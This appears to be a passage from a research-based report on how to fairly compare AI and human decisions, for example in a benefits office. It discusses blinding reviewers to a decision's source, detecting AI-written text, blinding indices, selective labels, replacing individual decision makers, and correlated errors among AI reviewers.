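A smaller French experiment separated the effect of knowing who or what made the first reading from the effect of that reading's quality. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each second reader saw boxes drawn around suspicious areas by either an AI system or one of five radiologists. The boxes looked the same whichever source had drawn them. For a random half of the cases, the researchers revealed the source.

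The second readers corrected an error in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6 percent when they did not. Because the researchers chose at random when to reveal the source, knowing it probably caused the difference. The second readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. This may be partly due to the kind of mistakes the AI made. For instance, it often flagged large, harmless calcium deposits, and second readers corrected those mistakes far more often than its mistakes about harmless lumps.

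Extra scrutiny of the AI led the second readers to dismiss 13 of its correct findings, while they apparently dismissed none from a human first reader. They made the right final decision 80.8 percent of the time after an AI reading and 85.0 percent after a human one, mainly because this AI raised more false alarms. The sample was small and contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the percentages would be different in practice.

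In a working clinic, telling readers whether a decision came from a person or a machine could be worthwhile if it helps them catch more errors. But in a test that compares the two, if the arbitrator examines the machine's decision more sceptically than the person's, the result no longer measures the difference between their decisions.

### Committing to an answer first

An office can preserve an official's independent judgment by recording it before showing them the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the predictions and could revise it.

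When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its predictions immediately reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered before seeing them. With so few participants, chance could explain that gap. A red triangle flagged any finding for which the AI's confidence reached 60 percent, and comparing findings just below and just above that threshold gives clearer evidence that the flags themselves influenced the radiologists. Among those who saw the predictions from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 percent just below the threshold to 48 percent just above it, although the AI was only slightly more confident. Among those who had already answered, it rose from 25 to 40 percent.

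The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. This protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but they also missed out on some good advice. On the findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the other group. When the AI was right, they scored 94 percent and the other group scored 96. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 90 and 91 percent, and the AI alone scored 94 percent.

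People who commit to a judgment first can still change their minds. In PRAIM, radiologists had already judged an examination unsuspicious when the safety net alerted them, yet they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Alerts were rare, concerned only the most suspicious images and pointed to a specific place, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to compare 33 predictions per X-ray with their own answers. A benefits office could use PRAIM's design and interrupt an official only when the system strongly disagrees, showing the document that the official may have overlooked.

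A test of the AI against an unaided official should use the provisional answer. Recording both answers would let the office compare the AI with each, and doing so took the veterinary radiologists no extra time.

### What later cancers can settle

Researchers can check arbitrators' decisions in breast screening because a cancer that arbitrators wrongly dismiss is still there and may show up within a few years. Warren and colleagues could therefore count the 93 women for whom arbitrators had wrongly overruled the AI.

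Even this check has gaps, because some tumours that screening finds would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, the clearest increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues warn that some women with this diagnosis may receive treatment they don't need. Serious misses are also rare. Nearly 106,000 women took part in MASAI, but the main result rested on 175 interval cancers, which is why the range of uncertainty was so wide.

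Most decisions cannot be checked this way, because the decision itself changes what happens next, as when a family is refused housing support. An arbitrator could habitually side with officials against the system, or with the system against officials, for years without any later event exposing the bias. The office therefore has to prevent the bias from the start by hiding from the arbitrator which decision is the system's.

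## Can reviewers be kept from knowing which decision is the machine's?

An office can only partly hide which decision is the machine's. Editing can leave human reviewers guessing, but current AI models recognise AI text almost every time, and some clues are in the reasons for a decision, which reviewers need to see. The office should still hide the source as well as it can, because people often judge the same work differently when they know who or what produced it.

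### The effect of a name

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer-science conference on whether knowing who wrote a paper changes how reviewers judge it. The experimenters split the reviewers at random into a single-blind group, which saw the authors' names and employers, and a double-blind group, which did not. Every paper got two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names and employers multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. A paper with an even chance of a positive review would therefore have a 62 percent chance if reviewers saw a famous author's name on it, and 68 percent if they saw a top company's.

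The reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions, so some of the difference may come from which papers each group reviewed. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Nobel and novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. In their main comparison, the invitation named neither author, so a name could not influence who agreed to review. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or none, and 313 reviewers sent in reports.

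| Name on the paper | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also readier to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same data.

That result came from a single paper with an extreme contrast between its authors. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. Reviewers probably infer much less from a university's name than from a Nobel prize.

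### The effect of the label "AI"

A benefits office can easily remove the official's name from a decision, but reviewers may also judge the decision differently if they know a machine made it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice. About half saw it labelled as AI-written and the rest as human-written, regardless of its real source. The AI's advice scored 4.05 on average and the human advice 3.46, while advice labelled human scored 3.91 and advice labelled AI 3.60. If the label affects both kinds of advice equally, accurate labels would hide about half of the AI's lead, reducing it from 0.59 points to 0.28.

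Labels do not always change average ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, as AI-written, or with no author line, and found no reliable difference in the ratings. However, readers with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written. If the same holds for officials, an unblinded win rate would depend on how many AI enthusiasts and sceptics were on the panel.

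Removing the labels may not stop reviewers from suspecting that a decision is the machine's. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Reviewers in a blinded test know that every pair contains one human decision and one AI decision, so they have a reason to look for the machine's.

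Automated graders, the AI models that judge comparisons in place of human reviewers, may need blinding too. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. They changed only that statement and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. No reviewer's ratings differed significantly between papers whose authors said AI had helped with the writing, code or research and the same papers with a statement that no AI was used.

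The ratings fell when the statement gave AI a larger role. All six reviewers marked papers down when told that AI had done all the work. Three also did so when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. When the researchers asked for a rating without a written review, this second statement lowered Gemini 4 Argon's rating by 0.48 points on a ten-point scale and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.19.

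Even the smaller penalty could determine whether a paper is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4 percent of papers that a single AI reviewer rates highest. They then added a disclosure of the AI agent to one accepted paper at a time. With Sonnet as the reviewer, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than after a second review without it. A small penalty is enough to reject a paper near the cut-off, and it could also change the result of a pairwise comparison between two decisions of similar quality.

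The AI reviewers may have had reason to be more suspicious of experiments run by an AI agent, but Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to check the evidence rather than lower the mark without checking. Knowing the source helped the second readers in the French mammography experiment correct errors, but a fair comparison needs equal scrutiny of both decisions.

### How often people can tell

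Scientists reviewing anonymous papers usually do not know who wrote them. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computing conferences to name an author if they thought they could. Between 74 and 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess, but when reviewers did guess, they were right 72 to 85 percent of the time. In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, Shah (2023) reports that most reviewers at a 2023 theory conference also said they did not know who the authors were and could not guess.

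A benefits reviewer has a much easier task, because there are only two possible answers and guessing is right half the time. Many people do little better than guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Average accuracy was 58 percent for personal statements, academic manuscripts and essays. Of 24 results on text of all kinds, only two were clearly above chance.

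That count may understate how good people are at the task. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people judging, regardless of how many texts each read. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but under this method two people are too few for the result to count as clearly above chance. People also seem to do better when they expect a machine. In a small study of online conversation, participants identified their partner correctly 52 percent of the time without a warning and 85 percent of the time when they knew it might be a chatbot.

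People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people judged articles, half of them by journalists and half by AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles, but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI. Five who often used it caught 93 percent and mistook 4 percent of the human articles for AI. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles. They noticed formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that AI often uses, such as "crucial" and "testament".

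The articles came from models that are now about two years old, and the newest of them, OpenAI's o1-pro, almost completely fooled one of the five frequent users. Newer models may be harder to recognise. But far more people now use AI every day, so an office's reviewers could include several who recognise its prose as easily as those five did. The office would learn more from a pilot test on its own reviewers than from an average from other studies.

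### AI models as detectors

Current AI models are better than most people at recognising AI-generated text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested models on single documents, without web access or other tools. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. A reviewer who pastes both decisions into a chatbot could therefore learn which is the machine's, so the office has to forbid this or have reviewers work on computers without AI tools. The office also cannot assume that an automated grader is blind just because the decisions are unlabelled.

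A model may even recognise the person who wrote a decision. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It succeeded far more often with reviewers who were familiar to it from their other writing, and never with those it rated as completely unfamiliar. A model therefore probably couldn't identify an official whose letters have never appeared online, but it might identify a judge with hundreds of published opinions.

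Rewriting the text may not hide its source from these models, because they can also detect whose ideas it contains. Desai and colleagues asked separately who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. When AI had written the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas as human 99 percent of the time and AI ideas as AI 89 percent of the time. AI had only lightly polished some of the texts with human ideas, so a thorough rewrite might hide more. But precise factual and technical detail was one sign of human ideas, and removing such detail from a housing decision would often remove the reasons for it.

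### Disguising the source

The easiest measures are those taken before anyone writes a decision. The office can give the official and the system the same form, with the same headings and word limit. Setting the limit in advance lets both choose what to leave out, whereas cutting finished work to equal length, as the Boston researchers did with the lists of diagnoses, may remove its best point.

Names and file data are easy to remove, but other clues are part of the text. Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, leaves phrases such as "in our previous work" to a human editor, because software can't reliably remove them without damaging the content. In a housing decision, "When I phoned the landlord" suggests a human author, but the call may also be the best evidence in the file. An editor could write "the landlord confirmed by telephone",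 which keeps the evidence but still reveals the source if the system cannot make calls.

Rewriting both decisions in one style is the most thorough way to hide which is the machine's. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals by experts and by an AI system. All the proposals followed one template, with fields such as the problem, the method and a step-by-step plan for experiments. A language model then rewrote them all in the same style. In a small check, expert judges could tell the AI's proposals from the human ones 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

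Russell and colleagues found that paraphrasing did not disguise the AI's articles. Their five frequent users still identified every paraphrased article by majority vote, probably because only the AI's articles were paraphrased and readers still saw AI prose next to human prose. Si and colleagues put both sides through the same model, so both were in AI prose. An office that rewrites either decision should therefore rewrite both.

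Having a model rewrite the decisions can change their content. Suppose an official believed an applicant because she gave the same dates in two interviews months apart. A model might shorten this to "the applicant's account was credible", which leaves out the reason. It might also repair a muddled argument, so that reviewers credit the official or the system with clarity that the original lacked. One of the researchers on the proposal study read every rewritten human proposal to make sure that nothing was missing. The benefits office would need someone to check both decisions in each pair for additions as well as omissions.

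Rewriting also hides differences in writing that matter to applicants, who have to understand why the office refused them. The office can test the original letters separately for clarity. It can also show reviewers a random half of the pairs in the original wording and the other half rewritten. If reviewers, with no ties allowed, prefer the machine's decision in 60 percent of the original pairs but only 50 percent of the rewritten ones, then either its prose was making its decisions look better or the rewriting damaged its reasons. Someone would have to read the rewritten pairs the machine lost to find out which.

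### Asking reviewers to guess

The office can check whether the disguise works by asking reviewers which decision they think was the machine's, and letting them answer "don't know". According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most medical trials never measure whether their blinding worked. Asking reviewers to guess may start them thinking about the source, as Le Goues and colleagues warn about their own survey. The office should therefore ask only after a reviewer has recorded a choice, and preferably only on that reviewer's last few pairs.

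Medical researchers often summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index. For a set of pairs, it is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" included in the total. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, 0 fits random guessing, and −1 means that everyone was wrong. Suppose reviewers guess on 200 pairs and are right on 90, wrong on 50 and unsure on 60:

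(90 − 50) / 200 = 0.20

*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, classes a blinding index of 0.2 or more as unblinded. Other researchers accept values up to 0.3. The Boston evaluators were right in 59 percent of cases and wrong in about 25 percent, so their index was about 0.34, too high to count as blinded by either standard.

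Neither cut-off shows how far the leak could move the result, because that also depends on how strongly reviewers react to what they believe. Suppose reviewers choose a decision 10 percentage points less often when they believe it is the machine's. Correct guesses then reduce how often they choose the machine's decision, but wrong guesses increase it because reviewers mark down the official's decision instead.

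| Guess | Pairs | Change in the machine's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | −9 |
| Wrong | 50 | +5 |
| Don't know | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | −4 |

The machine wins four fewer times in 200, a loss of two percentage points, which is the index multiplied by the ten-point reaction. With the Boston index, the loss would be 3.4 points. If every reviewer knew the source, the loss would be ten points, twice the five-point non-inferiority margin that the benefits office allowed. If the panel favoured AI, the machine would gain these points instead of losing them.

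### When a correct guess is not a leak

The calculation assumes that reviewers first guess the source and then let the guess affect their choice. They may instead choose the better decision first and base their guess on that. Suppose reviewers compare 200 perfectly disguised pairs and prefer the machine's decision 120 times and the official's 80 times. If they always assume that the better decision is the machine's, they guess correctly 120 times and wrongly 80 times, which gives an index of 0.20 even though nothing revealed the source. If they always assume that the better decision is the official's, the index is −0.20, which could cancel out the effect of real clues to the source and make poor blinding look perfect.

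Some evidence suggests that people guess the source of what they are judging from its quality. In the drug trial *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 20 of the 26 patients who correctly guessed that they were taking a placebo gave their lack of improvement as a reason. At one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, reviewers accepted 7 percent of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22 percent of those with a correct guess and 25 percent of those with only wrong guesses. Recognising a famous author can't explain the acceptance rate for papers with only wrong guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to guess when they thought a paper was good. With art, people seem to take quality as a sign of human work, since *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love an AI-generated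 work tend to think a human made it.

The office should therefore ask reviewers why they made each guess. "It used the word 'crucial' three times" points to a leak, while "it dealt with the medical letter properly" points to a judgment of quality. These explanations are only a rough guide, because people do not always know what led them to a guess.

A small experiment gives better evidence. The office can truthfully label the two decisions in a random set of extra pairs, which don't count towards the result, and compare the machine's win rate in the labelled and unlabelled pairs. If the main test has 1,051 independent comparisons, about 350 labelled ones would be enough to detect a ten-point difference 90 percent of the time. A clear difference would show that labels affect this panel's choices and that the blinding hid at least some information about the source. If there is no difference,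 the reviewers may not care about the source, or they may have recognised it all along. Their guesses can help distinguish these explanations, because an index near 1 would mean that they could already identify the source without labels.

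## Do reviewers choose the decision that turns out better?

Blinding can stop reviewers from favouring a decision because a human or an AI made it, but they can still prefer the worse decision. Few researchers have checked experts' choices against later results. In two settings where they have, conference papers and tutoring, the experts' ratings predicted those results poorly.

### Consistency and length

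NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that the committees reached different decisions on about 26 percent of these papers in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021. The conference rejects most submissions, so two committees will agree on many rejections by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021.

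These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected about 75 percent of the papers the other accepted. The real committees were therefore only about a third of the way from random choice to full agreement. Reviewers this inconsistent would push a benefits office's win rate towards 50 percent, making it easier for a bad machine to pass a non-inferiority test.

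Reviewers agree more on some questions than on others. When two scientists in the same 2026 study rated the same criticism of a paper, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on how significant it was on a three-level scale. Officials may likewise agree that a decision misstates the applicant's income but disagree about how much that matters.

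Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the 2014 submissions for seven years. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, but a panel in a benefits office might have the same pattern, reliably catching an unlawful refusal but having little idea which of two competent decisions will serve a family better.

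An agreement rate can also hide the kind of mistake a machine makes. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested an automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. On papers from 2025 the figure was 66 percent, the same as for the human committees at NeurIPS in 2021, but the automated reviewer and the committees erred in opposite directions.

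| | Rejected papers that the other side had accepted | Accepted papers that the other side had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer | 17% | 52% |

The two conferences received different papers, so the comparison is approximate. But a conference that let this reviewer make its decisions because of the 66 percent figure would probably accept many more papers that its own committees would have rejected.

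Presentation affects expert judgment too. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews from NeurIPS 2022 without adding useful information, then randomly assigned people to rate either the original or the longer version. The longer versions received higher ratings. By contrast, the longer answers that lawyers preferred in *JudgmentBench* may have covered more of the problem. Better formatting probably contributed to GPT-5's higher win rate in *GDPval*. Training can also make a system's errors more persuasive.

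### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers often can't check a reviewer's choice by waiting to see which decision was right. Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant until trial. If the judge releases him, the court will learn whether he commits another crime, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what would have happened had he been released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", anyone can observe. When a reviewer prefers a machine's decision to release this defendant over the judge's decision to detain him, nobody can tell from court records whether the reviewer was right.

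Researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that is not in the file.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare decisions despite this gap. The researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either release people on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score risks such as committing a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers showed the judge this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

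The judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone who then commits a crime, which the records show. The other is to demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, which they never show. Because the assignment was random, however, both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each additional person of this kind whom the judge releases is one fewer who faces unnecessary bail. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people:

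| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 590 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

With the recommendation, the judge correctly releases 30 more people and so makes 30 fewer unnecessary demands for bail. Ten fewer releases are also followed by a crime. The recommendation has therefore prevented 40 errors, although nobody knows how many of the 300 demands for bail without it, or the 280 with it, were unnecessary.

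Judging the algorithm alone is harder because it never decided a case, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in each one. Where it agreed with the judge, they were either both right or both wrong. Where the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, the person's later conduct shows which was right. The outcome needed to compare them is missing only where the judge demanded bail and the algorithm recommended release. For those cases, the researchers calculated the algorithm's best and worst possible results.

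This can be enough to settle the comparison. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, list 943 cases that the judge decided without the algorithm's recommendation. The judge was more lenient than the algorithm in 195 of them and harsher in 89. If a quarter of the 195 people went on to commit a crime, the algorithm would have been right in about 49 of those cases and the judge in about 146, a lead of 97 for the judge. Even if the algorithm was right in all 89 cases where the judge was harsher, it would still have made more errors than the judge.

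Across 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but did not make significantly fewer errors. The algorithm alone would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, while the difference in releases followed by a crime was generally not significant. The researchers then varied how much each kind of error counted. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. At the lower weights they tried, neither was clearly better.

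Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. These findings are weak evidence about current AI systems, because the scoring system is a simple formula, Llama 3 is several generations old, and neither could read the whole file. The analysis also used interim data covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The method defines a correct decision only by what the person would do if released, and ignores whether bail would have prevented the crime.

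A blinded comparison also depends on weights, because a reviewer choosing between "release" and "bail" must decide how bad each possible mistake would be. A win rate does not record that judgment. If the panel cares twice as much about new crimes as the public does, it will prefer a harsher machine than the public would. The office should therefore write down how much each kind of error counts before it asks anyone to choose.

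A benefits office could copy the Wisconsin design by showing officials the system's recommendation for a random half of applications and leaving the decisions to them. If the office wants to know which families would lose their homes without support, it can find out only for those it refuses. It could therefore check the cases where the official refused support and the system would have granted it, but not those where the official granted support and the system would have refused it. The office would learn more about whether the system is too generous than about whether it is too strict, although being too strict is the greater danger to families.

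### Replacing some people and keeping others

So far the comparison has been with a single human standard, but a machine may be better than some officials and worse than others. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, tested doctors individually. They used records from a free health check for couples in China planning to have a child. The records include both the doctor's risk assessment and the outcome of the pregnancy.

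The researchers trained an algorithm to predict abnormal births. It was only moderately accurate. Given one pregnancy that ended in an abnormal birth and one that did not, it would rate the first as riskier about 68 percent of the time. The algorithm can be set to give more or fewer warnings. Giving more catches more abnormal births but also raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal births wrongly flagged. The algorithm outperforms a doctor if some setting catches more abnormal births without more false alarms, or gives fewer false alarms without missing more abnormal births. Because some doctors had seen few patients, the researchers replaced a doctor only if they had strong statistical evidence that the algorithm outperformed that doctor.

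By this standard the algorithm beat 46.1 percent of the doctors. The researchers then used data they had set aside to test a mixed system, in which the algorithm replaced those doctors and the rest kept deciding. The share of abnormal births caught was 46.6 percent higher than with the doctors alone, and the false-alarm rate was 10.1 percent lower. The algorithm replaced 53.3 percent of doctors in rural clinics and 37.1 percent in urban ones.

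Feng and colleagues also warn that comparing a machine with the average human can make people look less skilled than they are. Some doctors in their data flagged almost every patient and others hardly any. Suppose two doctors and an algorithm are equally good at reading the evidence, and for each of them the share of abnormal births caught is the square root of the false-alarm rate. One doctor is cautious and the other relaxed:

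| | False-alarm rate | Abnormal births caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 64% | 80% |
| Relaxed doctor | 4% | 20% |
| Average of the two doctors | 34% | 50% |
| Algorithm with the same false-alarm rate | 34% | 58% |

The algorithm seems to beat the average doctor by eight points, although it has no more skill than either doctor. It adds consistency, which does benefit patients, but the clinic could also get that by agreeing on a common standard for its doctors.

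The test assumes that each doctor applies one standard to all patients. A doctor who hesitates to discourage older couples, for example, may look less skilled but actually have different values. A warning may also have changed the outcome by leading a couple to seek treatment, and the test would then count the doctor's helpful warning as a false alarm.

A person whose decisions turn out worse than the algorithm's may still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair patients who are identical or nearly identical in the data the algorithm uses, swap the doctor's decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and check whether the swapped decisions fit the patients' outcomes as well as the real ones did. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the data, swapping should make no difference on average.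 If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctor was probably using other information, such as how the patient looked or what they said.

They applied the test to emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The physicians' decisions to admit patients or send them home seemed to contain information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. A hospital that replaced the physicians with the score because it was more accurate would lose that information.

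The same could happen in a benefits office. The system might win most comparisons even though officials sometimes notice on the phone that an applicant is afraid of the person she lives with. Before removing the officials, the office could run such a test on old cases with known outcomes, though selective labels limit which outcomes it has. If the test finds that officials have information missing from the file, the office can try to record it there for the system to use, or keep officials for the kinds of case where it matters.

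### Preferred lessons and actual learning

Tutoring allows a more direct check, because a student can take a test before and after a lesson. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both what experts thought of AI teaching materials and how much students learned from AI tutors. The subject was the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate schools.

For the expert ratings, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons. In each one, they saw a student's marked practice test and two lesson plans with practice problems, without knowing which AI model had written each plan. They judged the plans on criteria such as whether they addressed the student's mistakes and whether the answers were correct, and could declare ties. The tutors had clear preferences, and Anthropic's models, particularly the Opus models, did well.

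In the learning study, 2,383 people took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Scores rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points in the video group, which briefly reviewed the first test before watching, and by 14.9 in the group with human tutors. Average gains for the 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with no statistically significant difference among them (p = 0.755). Opus 4.8 with high reasoning had the largest average gain, but Opus 5 came tenth with 12.6. Northcutt and colleagues note that models that experts ranked poorly still produced gains similar to those from human tutors.

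One reason may be that the experts saw only the plan, while students experienced the whole hour. A reviewer comparing two plans cannot see how long a student will wait for an answer. In the maths sessions, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not find the same pattern in the verbal sessions.

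The study shows that experts can clearly rank AI tutors even when their students' results are too similar to tell apart. A school that chose its tutor by the ranking alone might pay more for little or no extra learning. Expert preferences could still have some value, because the study could have missed real differences of a few points. Each AI tutor taught only about 150 to 180 of the students in this comparison, and the uncertainty on its average gain was usually more than two points either way. The experts also compared AI plans only with other AI plans, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred a human tutor's plan, or whether that preference would have predicted learning.

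The comparison of AI with human tutors measured how much students learned, and the AI did well. Students taught by any of the AI tutors gained 0.58 points less on average than those taught by humans, after adjusting for differences between the groups (the range of uncertainty runs from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more). The researchers treated differences of up to 4.09 points as equivalent. That limit is generous, since human tutoring added only about seven points over the videos, but the result would also have met a much stricter one. The study did not establish equivalence for verbal questions alone. It also used few human tutors and tested students only straight after the lesson.

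### Errors with a common cause

A win rate counts the system's losses but cannot show whether they have the same cause. Suppose officials decide 5 percent of applications wrongly, for unrelated reasons, while the system decides 4 percent wrongly, all from applicants whose tenancy papers are in a foreign language. If reviewers always recognise the better decision, the system wins about 56 percent of the cases in which exactly one side is wrong, and so passes the test.

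Now suppose everyone with a wrong decision asks for a second look. If a second official's mistakes are independent of the first's, only 5 percent of the first official's errors remain, which leaves 0.25 percent of applications wrong. Running the system again repeats the misreading and leaves all 4 percent wrong. The system made fewer errors at first but now leaves 16 times as many, all affecting the same group of people.

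Errors that tend to occur on the same cases are called correlated. People make them too. In most of the Norwegian interval cancers, both readers had judged the mammogram normal. A second official would therefore help less in practice than in this example. The office needs to know whether machines make the same mistakes as one another more often than people do.

The 2026 study of scientific peer review covered 82 papers. Each had up to three human reviews and usually three by AI models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The researchers split every review into separate criticisms and compared pairs from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 20.9 percent of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4 percent of pairs from two humans, and 5.1 percent of pairs from one of each.

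Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would therefore only slightly reduce the variety of a panel's criticisms, but replacing all of them would reduce it much more. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83 percent of the points that human reviewers had criticised in the papers, but made only 46.3 percent of the human reviewers' criticisms.

The contrast between AI and human reviewers is probably exaggerated. All three models had the same instructions, which asked for at most five major criticisms, while the human reviewers could list any number of points, large or small. Two short lists of the most serious problems will overlap more than two long lists. Overlap also doesn't imply shared error, because two reviewers who both spot a real flaw should agree.

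The scientists' comments point more directly to shared mistakes. In 54 of them, the scientists complained that an AI reviewer did not know the norms of the field. One AI reviewer, for example, demanded data that particle physicists at CERN do not usually publish. In another 37, an AI reviewer had said that something was missing when it was in the paper. Human reviewers rarely had these weaknesses, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. These results suggest that the three models' errors are correlated, but the study did not measure how often the models made the same mistake on the same paper, so it does not show how large the problem is.

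The 45 scientists who rated the reviews were not blinded, because their rating sheets used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1" and the AI's criticisms had a distinctive format. This may have affected their ratings. They rated 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the human reviewer they considered best. Yet they judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole to be at least as good as that reviewer's only 48.6 percent of the time. They may have been harder on the AI in their overall verdicts, or they may have noticed faults that the separate ratings missed. The overlap figures do not depend on these opinions, because another model, GPT-5.4, matched the criticisms. It agreed with human labels on 92.7 percent of a sample of 164 pairs, and the researchers corrected for its errors.

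To look for correlated errors, a benefits office has to read the cases its system lost and sort them by cause. If 30 of 200 losses involve foreign-language papers, which appear in only 2 percent of applications, the office has found a fault that the win rate did not show. It can then send those applications to officials until someone fixes the fault. A second AI system would be a useful check only if the office first confirms, on the same cases, that the second system does not make the same mistake.

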